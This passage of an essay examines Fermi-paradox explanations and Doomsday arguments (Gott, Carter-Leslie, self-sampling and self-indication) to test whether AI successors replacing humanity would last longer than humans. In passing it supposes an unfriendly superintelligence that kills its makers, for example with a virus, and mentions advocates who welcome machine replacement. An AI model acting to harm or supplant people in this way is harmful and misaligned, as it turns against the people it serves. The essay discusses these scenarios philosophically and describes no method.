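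This agreement is weak support because the lifespan comes from Garrett's scenario, not the observations, and many other lifespans fit the observations just as well. Garrett notes that biologists often put the chances of life, intelligence and technology many orders of magnitude lower than astronomers do. If their combined chance is one in a million, civilisations could transmit for a million years each and the galaxy would still contain only 0.1 of them on average.

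Garrett's later paper, *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), replaces L with the time for which we can detect a civilisation, which may be far shorter than its life. It assumes that technology improves exponentially and that we can detect it only between a lower level of sophistication, K_min, and an upper level, K_max. The detectable period is then ln(K_max/K_min)/α, where α is the growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by the doubling time. If the upper level is a million times the lower, a civilisation whose technology doubles every 25 years is detectable for about 500 years. The period falls to about 100 years if technology doubles every five years, and to about 20 if it doubles every year. Such a civilisation might last for aeons after we could no longer detect it. Garrett thus explains the silence with civilisations that may live almost indefinitely, whereas his earlier work explained it with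 civilisations that die young.

The earlier argument also has a gap. Garrett describes two kinds of AI disaster, and only one of them, a war, destroys the machines. In the other, a superintelligence that no longer needs its makers gets rid of them, perhaps with a virus, and could then spread through the galaxy. This second disaster would explain why we see no biological aliens, but not why we see no machines.

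The economist Robin Hanson had made this objection to AI-based explanations more than a decade earlier. In *The Great Filter* (1998), he reasons that since the space near us seems dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to life that expands and lasts. The Great Filter is whatever makes that chance so low. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means unfriendly AI) quotes his later remark that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". In a recent interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, he adds that it would be pretty bad if AI killed all the humans, but that this makes little difference to whether the galaxy ends up looking inhabited. To be the filter, AI would also have to destroy itself or permanently stop growing.

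*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* argues that AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before the development of AI, and probably before us if AI is easy to build. That conclusion is comforting, but it is less clear what the absence of visible alien civilisations implies about how long a machine civilisation would last. Suppose n civilisations close enough for us to see reached our stage long enough ago for their successors to have spread, and each had a chance r of producing a visible, lasting civilisation. We would expect to see about n × r of these. We see none, so if n is a million, r can hardly be more than a few in a million, but if n is zero, we can't infer anything about r. A low r would also be bad news for humans aided by AI, or their alien equivalents, because r covers every kind of lasting, visible civilisation.

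Successors might also last without being seen. Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggest that an AI might want nothing outside its own solar system, or that self-sustaining industry might be too large to fit in a starship, which would keep machines within reach of spare parts from home. They also suggest that machines might expand so close to the speed of light that we would see them only shortly before they arrived. Another commenter objects that if such fast expansion were common, most civilisations with empty skies would have arisen earlier in the history of the universe than ours, before the expanding ones took the available planets. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* suggests that a civilisation with self-running industry would at least send out quiet probes and archives, which we could easily have missed.

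Hanson now worries most about a stable world government that enforces rules against expansion. A civilisation under such a government would stay roughly the same size. If AI successors set one up, they could last a very long time on a single planet without anyone elsewhere knowing.

*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) proposes that there may be no single filter, only the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe. In the constant-hazard model, even a low hazard is enough to make long survival very unlikely. Hanson allows about a million years for a civilisation to fill its galaxy. At the successors' illustrative hazard of 0.01% a year, a tenth of the human hazard, the chance of lasting that long is roughly one in 10^43. To last for millions of years, a civilisation of either kind would have to keep reducing its hazard, and do so early enough to survive in the meantime.

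## How does a Doomsday argument estimate the time left?

Unlike the estimates so far, a Doomsday argument doesn't start from particular dangers. It assumes that our place in history is typical and works out how much history is probably left. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter presented the idea in a 1983 lecture, and Leslie developed it. They count people and use the count to revise an existing forecast. Gott published a different version in 1993, in which he usually counts years and claims to forecast how long something will last from its age alone.

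### Carter and Leslie's version

Your birth rank is your position in the order of all human births. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts births up to 2022 at about 117 billion, so people alive today have ranks somewhat above 100 billion. The count is rough because it starts with two people in 190,000 BCE and relies on guesses about population and birth rates for almost all the time since. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method, and Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* suggests the figure is far too small.

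*Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 1996) explains the reasoning with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards, and you don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten if the urn is the small one and one in a million if it is the large one. If you first thought both equally likely, you should now be 99.999% sure that it is the small one. Carter and Leslie treat your birth rank like the number on the ball.

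To do that, they need the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your reference class who actually exist, past, present or future. The reference class is the set of observers from which you imagine yourself drawn, in this case all humans, including those not yet born. If N humans will ever live, SSA gives you a 1/N chance of having any particular birth rank from 1 to N.

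The physicist Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, works through a case with only two possible totals, 200 billion humans or 200 trillion. Suppose that, from what you know about wars, diseases and so on, you give the smaller total a probability of 1%. This is your prior, the probability before you take your birth rank into account. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior for each total by the chance of having your rank if that total is correct, and then divides by the sum:

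P(smaller total, given your rank) = (0.01 × 1/200 billion) / (0.01 × 1/200 billion + 0.99 × 1/200 trillion) = 10/10.99 ≈ 0.91.

The probability of the smaller total has risen from 1% to 91%. At roughly the present rate of 132 million births a year, humanity would reach 200 billion births in about 630 years and 200 trillion in about 1.5 million years. Your exact birth rank doesn't affect these probabilities unless it is above 200 billion, which would rule out the smaller total.

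Bostrom argues that your rank can be evidence even though every rank is improbable, because it could have been too high for the smaller total. Suppose you have lost your memory and don't know your rank. With the priors above, you should be 98.9% sure that it is over 200 billion, which would refute the smaller total. If it turns out to be lower, you should have more confidence in the smaller total, because it has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false.

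Nobody has been in that position, since we have always known roughly when we live. In 1996 Bostrom thought this didn't matter, provided we hadn't yet taken the evidence fully into account. He is less sure in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his later book *Anthropic Bias*. He had not found an imaginary case that would force a sceptic to accept the probabilities that SSA assigns to birth ranks.

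### How much depends on the prior?

The same calculation gives very different results for different priors.

| Prior for 200 billion humans | Probability after taking birth rank into account |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% |

*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* gives the first of these results and *The Doomsday Argument* gives the second. In every row, the odds on the smaller total increase a thousandfold because the larger total is a thousand times as big. Comparing 200 billion with 2 trillion would have raised the 1% prior to only about 9%. A realistic forecast would spread the prior over many possible totals, which makes the prior even harder to choose.

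Leslie accepts this. He claims only that the probability of an early end should go up, so someone who began extremely confident of a long future may remain fairly confident. He also thinks we can improve our chances, and hopes the argument will make people work harder to reduce the risks.

The update changes the average much less than it changes the most probable outcome. With a 1% prior on the smaller total, the expected number of humans was about 198 trillion before the update (0.01 × 200 billion + 0.99 × 200 trillion). Afterwards it is about 18 trillion, though the most probable total is now 200 billion. About 99% of that 18 trillion comes from the remaining 9% chance of the larger total. The update makes the larger total a thousand times less likely relative to the smaller one, but the larger total also includes a thousand times as many people. These two factors cancel, so the totals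 contribute to the average in proportion to their priors, 99 to 1. The expected number of humans therefore still depends on the prior, even if we accept Carter and Leslie's whole argument.

### Gott's version

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He assumed that nothing was special about the time of his visit, so the visit was equally likely to have come at any point in the Wall's whole lifetime.

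Let t be a thing's present age and T its total duration. The fraction x = t/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and has a 95% chance of lying between 0.025 and 0.975. The time left is T − t = t(1/x − 1), which is t/39 if x is 0.975 and 39t if x is 0.025. There is therefore a 95% probability that the time left is between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. For the Berlin Wall, this gave a range from about eleven weeks to 312 years, and the Wall came down 20 years later.

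Gott applied the rule to our species, which he took to be 200,000 years old, and got a 95% range of about 5,100 to 7.8 million years for its remaining time. He doesn't recommend using the rule at a friend's wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin.

The rule also gives the probability of lasting more than any number Y of further years. That happens if x is less than t/(t + Y), and since x is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the probability is

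P(more than Y further years) = t/(t + Y).

With Y equal to t, this is one half, so the median future is as long as the past.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland point out that Carter and Leslie's update always favours an earlier end, whereas under Gott's rule a greater age suggests a longer future. Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two, one that has been shooting for minutes and one for years. It seems sensible to expect the second to go on for longer.

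Gott's rule also makes no use of a personal prior. Someone who thought humanity had almost no chance of lasting another million years would have to raise their estimate to the rule's one in six (200,000/1,200,000).

Gott's rule has a built-in prior. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, sets out the version that counts births. The prior for the total number of births, N, is proportional to 1/N, which makes a total between one and ten trillion as probable as one between ten and a hundred trillion. SSA supplies a second factor of 1/N. For someone of birth rank r, the probability density of N is then r/N², and the probability that N exceeds any larger number n is r/n. This gives a 95% chance that the total is less than 20 times your rank. The factor is 20 rather than 40 because the remaining 5% is now all at the upper end. In this form, Gott's rule is Carter and Leslie's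 calculation with one particular prior.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, thinks this derivation is mistaken and that the rule needs a prior proportional to 1/T² instead. He would use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

### Why is the expected future infinite?

With a median of 200,000 years, one might guess that the expected future is about 200,000 years too. Under Gott's rule it is infinite.

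The expected number of further years is the sum of the chances of surviving to each future year, so a year that humanity has a 50% chance of reaching counts as half a year. Over the first L years, the sum is t × ln(1 + L/t), where ln is the natural logarithm. With t = 200,000, it grows as follows.

| Time ahead, L | Chance of lasting longer than L | Expected years within L |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 50% | 139,000 |
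| 7.8 million years | 2.5% | 738,000 |
| 1 billion years | 0.02% | 1.7 million |
| 1 trillion years | 0.00002% | 3.1 million |

Once L is large, each tenfold increase in L adds about another 460,000 years to the sum. The sum grows slowly but without limit, because the chance of surviving twice as long is always about half as great.

The average future is infinitely long even though every possible future in the calculation is finite. Gott assumes that humanity won't last for ever, and Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, complain that he doesn't justify this.

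The civilisation with an unknown hazard rate in the previous section had an infinite expected duration for the same reason. We can derive Gott's rule from hazard rates. Suppose the hazard h is constant but unknown, every value was equally likely at the start, and the civilisation has survived for t years. Its survival makes high hazards less likely, and the probability density of h is now t × e^(−ht). The chance of surviving Y more years at hazard h is e^(−hY), and averaging this over the probability density of h gives t/(t + Y). A comment on *An Attempted Derivation of the Lindy Effect*, a forum post about how past survival predicts future survival, notes that the median and every other percentile are still finite in such cases, even though the expected duration is infinite.

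This is a problem for premise 3, that replacement lengthens the expected duration of intelligent civilisation. If humanity's expected future is infinite, replacement can't lengthen it. If the successors' expected future is also infinite, comparing the two averages won't show which civilisation would last longer.

A slightly different prior removes the infinity. Benétreau-Dupin considers priors proportional to 1/N^γ, where γ is greater than 1, which make long futures less likely than Gott's prior does. Applied to years, such a prior changes the chance of lasting more than Y further years to (t/(t + Y))^γ, and the expected future becomes t/(γ − 1). For a species 200,000 years old:

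| γ | Median future | Chance of more than 7.8 million further years | Expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gott) | 200,000 years | 2.5% | infinite |
| 1.1 | 176,000 years | 1.7% | 2 million years |
| 2 | 83,000 years | 0.06% | 200,000 years |

The first two rows give very similar forecasts, and I can't think of any evidence that would favour one over the other. Yet the expected future is infinite in one and two million years in the other. A Doomsday estimate limits the probability of a very long future, but calculating the expected future also requires a prior for how quickly the probability of survival falls over extremely long periods. People who disagree about replacement are likely to disagree about that prior.

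### Years, births or observer-moments?

The forecast also depends on what we count. An observer-moment is a short stretch of one observer's experience. Bostrom has proposed a form of SSA in which you reason as if your present observer-moment were the random sample. Someone who lives 80 years then counts twice as much as someone who lives 40.

The table shows the results of applying Gott's rule to all three counts. The calculation for births uses a rate of 132 million a year from now on. The calculation for observer-moments uses, purely for illustration, an average lifespan of 30 years for people so far and a constant future population of 8.3 billion.

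| What we count | Amount so far | Median time left | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |
| Births | 117 billion | 890 years | 23 to 35,000 years |
| Observer-moments | 3.5 trillion years of life | 420 years | 11 to 16,000 years |

Counting births gives a much shorter estimate of the time left than counting years, because the population has grown so much. On the Population Reference Bureau's figures, more than half of all human births have taken place since the year 1, in about 1% of our species' history. SSA favours counting births, since a random human is more likely to live at a time when there are many people.

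Turning births into dates requires a forecast of the birth rate. *Our Infinite Predecessors* (2022) starts from the older figure of 60 billion births so far and gets an upper limit of 1.2 trillion, which humanity would reach in about eight millennia at 140 million births a year. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* uses 118 billion births so far and 132 million a year, and finds an 8% chance that humanity ends by 2100, a 50% chance by 2919 and a 95% chance by the year 19010. It also repeats the calculation from the standpoint of 1965, with 60 billion births so far and annual births growing by 2% a year, and finds a 50% chance by 2085. Most of the difference comes from the assumption about growth.

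We must also choose a reference class, the group whose births we count. Leslie thinks we may choose the class to suit our question. To estimate how many red balls are in an urn, we need only decide which shades count as red. Similarly, he thinks we may count much-modified descendants with three arms as human or leave them out.

*The Doomsday Argument* rejects this freedom. Suppose we were sure that the last people to know who discovered the structure of DNA would die out at the same time as humanity. We could then estimate the date of human extinction from the class of all humans or from the class of people who know about the discovery. The two classes would give different probabilities for the same event, even with the same prior, so we can't be free to choose between them. A class containing only people born on the same day as you or later is clearly too narrow, because you would be among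 its first members and should expect the end very soon. A class that included rocks would be too wide. Bostrom finds plenty of room for disagreement between these extremes.

A reference class can also end without humanity ending. A commenter on *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable* would count only people who think about such arguments. These people first appeared in about 1970, so the commenter estimates a 50% chance that there will be no more of them by 2082. But the post's author replied that people might lose interest in the arguments.

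Similarly, the version that counts births implies only that there will not be vastly more births. A war or a plague could limit the number, but so could a falling birth rate. If births dropped to a million a year, the next 117 billion would take 117,000 years. People who stopped ageing and having children could live on indefinitely without adding any births. Counting observer-moments would make that future less likely too, because those people would keep adding observer-moments.

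Humans might also become, or be replaced by, beings outside the reference class. The argument would then show only that this change will probably come before vastly more humans have been born, not how long the new beings will last.

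## What happens to the estimate if AI successors are counted?

A Doomsday argument estimates the future of its reference class, so its result for replacement depends on whether machines belong to that class. Take three possible futures, again with invented figures:

- Early extinction: 200 billion humans live, and nothing succeeds them (prior probability 10%).
- Long human future: 200 trillion humans live (45%).
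- Early replacement: 200 billion humans live, followed by 200 trillion AI successors (45%).

"Early" here means within about 630 years, if births continue at the present rate.

Under SSA, your chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the number of observers in the class. If only humans belong to it, the class has 200 billion members under both extinction and replacement, and Bayes' theorem gives

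P(replacement, given your rank) = (0.45/200 billion) / (0.10/200 billion + 0.45/200 trillion + 0.45/200 billion) ≈ 0.82.

If the class also includes AI successors, it has 200.2 trillion members if replacement occurs. The term 0.45/200 billion then becomes 0.45/200.2 trillion in both the numerator and the denominator, and the probability of replacement drops to about 0.004.

| Who is in the class | Early extinction | Long human future | Early replacement |
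|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before taking birth rank into account | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Humans only | 18% | 0.1% | 82% |
| Humans and successors | 99.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If the reference class includes only humans, replacement by AI goes from being as probable as a long human future to being a thousand times as probable. The odds of replacement over early extinction stay at 4.5 to 1, because the same number of humans live in both cases. Someone who reasons this way should expect few further humans, but has learned nothing about whether machines will follow them. If the class also includes machines, replacement loses as much probability as a long human future does, and the probability of early extinction rises from 10% to 99%.

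The difference between the last two rows comes from a single factor, the probability that an observer is human if replacement happens. If 200 trillion machines follow 200 billion humans, that probability is 1 in 1,001. Counting the successors therefore makes the fact that you are human evidence against replacement, which the estimate ignores if they are left out.

The choice of class also affects premise 3, that replacement lengthens the expected duration of intelligent civilisation. Suppose the successors might fail early, so that replacement has an even chance of producing 200 billion of them or 200 trillion. This is the average number of observers to expect, humans and machines together:

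| Who is in the class | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, before taking birth rank into account | 164 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Humans only | 1.1 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Humans and successors | 1.1 trillion | 0.8 trillion |

On the priors alone, the future without replacement is the larger one. With a class of humans only, the update shrinks the human future to less than a hundredth of its size and leaves the machine future untouched, so replacement seems to multiply the number of observers by about ninety. That advantage disappears if machines belong to the class. An advocate of replacement might cite a Doomsday argument to show that humans have little time left, and then assume that machines have plenty. That would depend entirely on keeping the machines out of the class. (These are averages of observers, and converting them into years would need a forecast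 of how many machines exist at once and how long each one lasts.)

### Reasons to count the machines

*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) points out that if civilisations commonly build machine minds that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer might be more likely to be artificial than biological. Since we are biological, one could conclude that such minds are probably rare.

An essay on the website Edge counts humans and artificial intelligences together. It assumes that we are likely to be typical of any collection of intelligent beings defined by general criteria rather than crafted to make us special. A randomly chosen human has a 0.1% chance of being among the first 0.1% of humans, and the essay treats the chance that we are among the first 0.1% of intelligent objects, "human or artificial", as similarly tiny. In the example, if AI replaces humans, the 200 billion humans are almost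 exactly the first 0.1% of all observers.

The essay therefore calls it "extremely unlikely" that humans will last for many millions of years, with or without the help of thinking machines, or that a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of another type, such as thinking machines, will supplant them. Because this judgment applies to humans aided by AI as well as to AI successors, typicality gives replacement no advantage over human survival with AI's help, the strongest alternative. The essay expects our demise within the next million years, but adds that typicality doesn't indicate whether AI will be the cause.

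People living ten thousand years ago would have reached the wrong conclusion by this reasoning. The essay accepts this and replies that 99.9% of all humans who ever live would be right to bet that they are not among the first 0.1%. That is true, but in the equivalent bet about intelligent objects, the machines win and every human who ever lived loses if replacement happens on the scale in the example. Whether it is still a good bet for a human depends on whether we should care how often humans win or how often observers of all kinds do, which is the reference class question again.

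The rule about general criteria also does not settle which beings to count, since "intelligent", "human" and "conscious" are all general criteria that we meet. Among conscious beings we may not be typical even now, because there are so many other animals.

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, starts from that problem. He uses the widest possible class, all conscious observers across all space and time. Humans are a tiny fraction of the conscious animals on Earth, perhaps even of the mammals, so a conscious being picked at random would hardly ever be human. Picking a random observer-moment doesn't help either. Pereira therefore weights each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it. If a human has far more conscious experience than a mouse, a random point in all experience may well fall inside a human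 mind. He compares this with the surface of the Earth, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans.

He then considers an AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- If we create one such AI, many will exist, because we or the AIs themselves will make more.
- If many exist, their minds will account for most of the conscious experience there ever is.
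- By the weighted sampling rule, they probably do not account for most of it.

He concludes that we will probably not create such an AI. He argues that this conclusion also makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is shorter than 100 miles makes it less likely to be longer than ten.

In the example, replacement and a long human future each had a probability of 0.4% when every individual counted equally. If individuals were instead weighted by the size of their minds, and each successor's mind were a thousand times the size of a human's, a long human future would stay at 0.4% but replacement would fall to about 0.0004%. On this reasoning, the richer the lives that advocates promise for the machines, the less likely those lives are. The expected amount of experience from replacement hardly changes, however, because replacement would contain a thousand times as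 much experience, which offsets its lower probability.

Pereira considers objections to the first two premises. If there were only a few superintelligent AIs living alongside us, he expects they would still outlast the relatively fragile human race and so have most of the experience in the end. A single AI that kept growing could also come to have most of it. Another objection is that future computers might use their power to simulate worlds full of human-level minds. He answers that a computer running a simulation can perform no more operations than it could without one, so simulated worlds must be simpler or slower than the world outside them. Simulated people could still outnumber real ones if the computer used little of its power to simulate their surroundings. He thinks their existence would be rather impoverished, though, and sees no reason to believe that ours is like that.

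The AIs might also not be conscious. Pereira discusses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces correct Chinese answers by following written instructions. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only manipulates symbols, understands nothing. Pereira replies that single neurons understand nothing either, yet the brain they make up is conscious. He adds that Searle's argument does not rule out a conscious machine built by methods closer to our own biology.

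He concludes that if these two premises are even plausible, we should be less confident in superintelligent AI. That is correct, but the drop may not be large. Suppose you give superintelligent AI a 90% chance, and a one-in-five chance of being too scarce or not conscious enough to dominate if it comes. Even if the sampling rule excludes every future in which AI dominates, 18% remains for AI that doesn't dominate and 10% for no superintelligent AI. Your confidence then falls from 90% to 18/28, or 64%, because most of the excluded probability goes to AI that doesn't dominate.

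The third premise is the weakest. Pereira introduces the weighting because humans are not typical without it, then uses the typicality of humans to make a forecast. He admits that nobody knows whether human minds are large enough to make up for our small numbers, and suggests that we might one day find out by measuring consciousness. If we found that fish or insects have most of the experience on Earth, we would already know that humans are atypical, and it would be less surprising if we were atypical in another way too.

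Pereira also concludes that few intelligent species in the universe can have built AI that dominates, because human-like minds should account for a reasonable share of all experience. Earth could still be an exception. He identifies no particular obstacle to superintelligent AI, but mentions that we might destroy ourselves first.

In all these calculations, machines make replacement less likely by being numerous or having a great deal of experience, not simply by belonging to a civilisation that lasts. Suppose the successors were a million machines that each ran for a billion years. If we count individuals, they add only a million observers to 200 billion humans, and the probability of replacement stays at 82%. If we count observer-moments instead, the probability falls to about 4%, because the machines have a thousand trillion years of experience, compared with ten trillion for humans who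 lived 50 years each.

### Reasons to leave them out

In August 1998, Bostrom and Hanson discussed the question on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Another member had suggested that most future minds might be uploaded humans and that we might be only halfway through the history of the "organic" human race. Bostrom (1998) replied in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"* by asking what was so relevant about being organic.

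Hanson then proposed treating biological and "postbiological" intelligences separately. Since you are biological, you should expect to be typical of biological minds, and if their numbers keep growing exponentially, you should expect them to last no more than a few decades longer. Hanson (1998) explained that he could become postbiological only by changing over during his own lifetime. He would then be one of the very first, so he could infer little about how many would follow. This is the "humans only" row of the example, where biological people disappear soon and the length of the machine era remains open.

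Bostrom replied that if biological and postbiological minds belong to one class, as tall and short people do, finding yourself biological indicates that postbiological minds do not vastly outnumber biological ones. But he wasn't sure they do, and he suspected "some kind of loophole for the transhumanist" if postbiological minds were fundamentally different from ours. In another message, he said that deciding which minds to include in the class, and whether posthumans are among them, might be the biggest remaining philosophical problem in anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact that we are observers of a particular kind).

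Hanson objected to putting humans and machines in a single class, citing a passage from Leslie's *The End of the World*. In it, Leslie imagines someone complaining that a class starting when humans split from Neanderthals comes too close to including only people born as late as oneself or later. Bostrom replied that this complaint is about making the class too narrow, while Hanson was objecting to making it too wide. Bostrom seems to be right, and if the complaint has any force here, it counts against leaving machines out, since that also puts a boundary of the class close to ourselves.

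Bostrom added that, as far as he knew, Leslie had never considered excluding postbiological minds for being too different. *The Doomsday Argument*, however, quotes a passage in which Leslie lets us choose the reference class to suit our question, even for descendants "with godlike intelligence". Leslie also thought the choice might not matter much. The next few centuries would be heavily populated if no disaster came, and he saw little chance that people would by then have transferred human thought to machines in a way that led anyone to call them human. The chapter objects that many who had studied the matter expected machines with human-level thought within the first half of this century. If AI replaced us within 630 years, the choice of class would matter a great deal.

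Leslie's freedom to choose the class leads to the same kind of contradiction here as with the people who know who discovered the structure of DNA. Someone who asks how many humans there will be may use the class of humans, and someone who asks how many intelligent beings there will be may use the wider class. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) likewise accepts inferences from many classes at once, each about its own total, as long as nobody builds bias into a class. But "200 billion humans and no successors" is an answer to both questions, and its probability is 18% using one class and 99% using the other.

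*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* treats this dependence on the reference class as the biggest problem with the Doomsday argument. If our descendants colonise the galaxy only after they start putting computers in their brains, whether the argument counts against colonisation depends on whether we still call them human. According to the paper, it is ridiculous that an ethical judgement about what counts as human should change our beliefs about a matter of fact.

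The same paper also has a case that closely parallels replacement. In it, you are convinced that at most a trillion humans will ever live, but think there may be intelligent beings on Jupiter, ten thousand trillion of them if there are any. By SSA with all intelligent observers in the class, finding yourself human cuts the odds that they exist by a factor of 10,000, without any new observation of Jupiter. Someone who finds that absurd should be equally suspicious of the 99% in the first table, which treats the successors just as this case treats the Jupiter-beings. This is a reason to distrust the wide class, but it doesn't show that the narrow one, which gives 82% for replacement, is correct.

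### What if the machines stop asking?

Haussler (2018), in *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future*, leaves later minds out in a different way, by limiting the reference class to human observer-moments spent pondering the future of the human lineage. Getting from "few such moments are left" to "doom is near" then requires the assumption that "only the dead lack curiosity". He reports that a growing number of scientists consider this the argument's greatest weakness. Without the assumption, it follows only that not many more people will spend their time on this question, which could happen in many ways besides extinction.

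Haussler applies the idea to aliens. He uses an estimate that our local group of galaxies is only about 0.1% of the way through the period in which it can produce intelligent life. If later species also wondered whether they were alone, it would be odd for us to be wondering so early. He compares a theory on which interstellar communication soon spares newcomers from wondering with one on which newcomers keep wondering. He divides the first half of the available energy into a hundred equal intervals. On the first theory all the wondering happens in the first interval, and on the second it is spread evenly over all of them, so our early position favours the first theory by a factor of about 100. He concedes that this does not rule out that many of the early species, including ours, will destroy themselves.

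Machines that replaced us might stop asking our question too. They would know how humanity had ended, though not how long their own civilisation would last, and they could wonder about that as we do. Even if they wondered much less often, it would matter, because there would be so many of them. Suppose that the class consists of those who ask, and that future humans go on asking as often as people do now:

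| How often successors ask, compared with humans | Early extinction | Long human future | Early replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often | 99.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| A hundredth as often | 71% | 0.3% | 29% |
| A thousandth as often | 31% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Never | 18% | 0.1% | 82% |

Replacement keeps most of its advantage only if machines are a thousand times less curious about this question than we are and humans stay curious about it. If future humans lost interest too, the argument wouldn't count against a long human future either, for the same reason, and replacement would be no more likely than that future.

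### A dilemma for advocates of replacement

These positions suggest a dilemma, though none of the writers puts it quite this way. An advocate who wants to avoid the 99% has to say why the successors don't belong in the class. One possible reason is that they have no experience. If they are conscious, the advocate must explain why a mind that can also reason about its place in history is not an observer like us.

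The argument that AI successors don't count because they lack experience is the easier of the two to defend. In the 1998 debate, Bostrom rejected a class that included inanimate objects, because if you could as easily have been a grain of sand, you would be extremely unlikely to be an observer. If observers must have experience, the same reasoning excludes machines that feel nothing, and the 82% for replacement stands. But then nobody enjoys the long future. For anyone who values that future for the experiences in it, as Faggella does when he talks of bliss beyond our imagining, this argument avoids the estimate by giving up premise 4, that the continuation is valuable.

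Someone who values knowledge or achievement for its own sake could accept this, but they would have to hold that an observer must be able to feel. If thinking about one's birth rank is enough to make something an observer, unfeeling machines count too, and the 99% figure applies again.

An advocate who is unsure whether the machines would be conscious can't avoid the choice for long, because doomsday reasoning turns that uncertainty into near-certainty that they would not be. If the 45% for replacement is divided equally between conscious and unconscious successors, and only the conscious ones are counted, the probability of early extinction becomes 31%, that of replacement by unconscious machines 69%, and that of replacement by conscious machines less than 0.1%. Given replacement, the probability that the machines are unconscious is therefore 99.9%.

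The forum post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* makes this half of the case. It infers a "slight update" towards the possibility that the minds filling most of the future will not be conscious in the relevant sense. The author calls the post a musing and is more inclined to think this kind of reasoning fails altogether.

A commenter on the post uses a thought experiment to show that the update is large. In each of two universes, 100 billion humans build an AI that kills them. In one the AI is conscious and becomes 10^50 minds, and in the other it is not conscious. Humans who use Doomsday reasoning conclude in both universes, with near certainty, that their AI is unconscious, so half of them are wrong. The commenter calls this wildly overconfident and notes that the conclusion disappears under a rival principle that favours hypotheses with more observers. Another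 commenter replies that if we can't separate the human observers from the machine ones, only one observer in 10^39 is wrong.

It is odd to infer whether machines can feel from the number of people born so far. Most of those surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) favoured the view that digital minds are possible in principle, and our birth ranks give us no reply to their reasons. An advocate who agrees with them will want a reason for leaving AI successors out of the count that still allows those successors to be conscious.

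The most promising reason to leave AI successors out of the reference class is that we already know we are not among them. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) notes that a reference class might include every being that could ever feel anything, or only exact copies of you as you are now, so a class could also reflect what you know about your position. *The Doomsday Argument* describes a man who is unsure whether humans are the only intelligent species or one of a million similar ones. He doesn't know his rank among all intelligent beings, but he does know that he is roughly the 60 billionth human. According to the chapter, he may spread his probabilities evenly over the possible positions of his species, but not over positions within it, since he knows his own position there. If he spreads them this way, the Doomsday calculation fails.

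This route doesn't require the advocate to give up any value, since the successors can be as conscious and as happy as anyone likes. But it doesn't help replacement in particular. You know you are not a far-future human as surely as you know you are not a far-future machine, so if that knowledge removes the machines from the class, it removes the later humans too. Your birth rank then has the same probability in all three futures, so their probabilities return to 10%, 45% and 45%. This removes the 99% result that counted against replacement, but also the 82% result that favoured it.

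To keep the 82%, an advocate would have to exclude the machines for a reason that doesn't apply to later humans. Pereira (2020) seems to do this when he sets out the standard Doomsday argument in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*. He limits the class to all humans who will ever exist, because observation has already ruled out our being anything else. But observation has also ruled out our being born in the year 3000, so this reason applies to later humans too. If the reason is good, it would also remove superintelligent AIs from the class he used to argue against them in 2017.

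That leaves Bostrom's possible loophole, that the new minds might be fundamentally different from ours. It would apply to machines but not to later humans, and some minds might be too strange for us to reason as if we might have been one of them. But advocates of replacement, from Moravec to the researcher at Faggella's symposium, often stress how much the machines would be like us. The stronger that likeness, the harder it is to justify leaving the machines out of the reference class. Uploads who remembered their human lives would be even harder to exclude, because some of them might be people who are already in the class.

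## How far should a Doomsday estimate be trusted?

An advocate of replacement who can't justify leaving machines out of the reference class can still avoid the 99% by adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA), which works whichever class we choose. Under SIA, you treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If one hypothesis has a thousand times as many observers as another, SIA multiplies its odds by a thousand. Learning your birth rank then divides them by a thousand, because any particular rank is that much less likely among so many observers.

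Olum writes this as two steps, where N is the total number of observers on a hypothesis and ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(hypothesis, given that you exist) ∝ N × prior

P(hypothesis, given your rank) ∝ (1/N) × N × prior = prior

The three futures from the previous section come out as follows.

| | Early extinction | Long human future | Early replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 45% | 45% |
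| After SIA, humans only | 0.02% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
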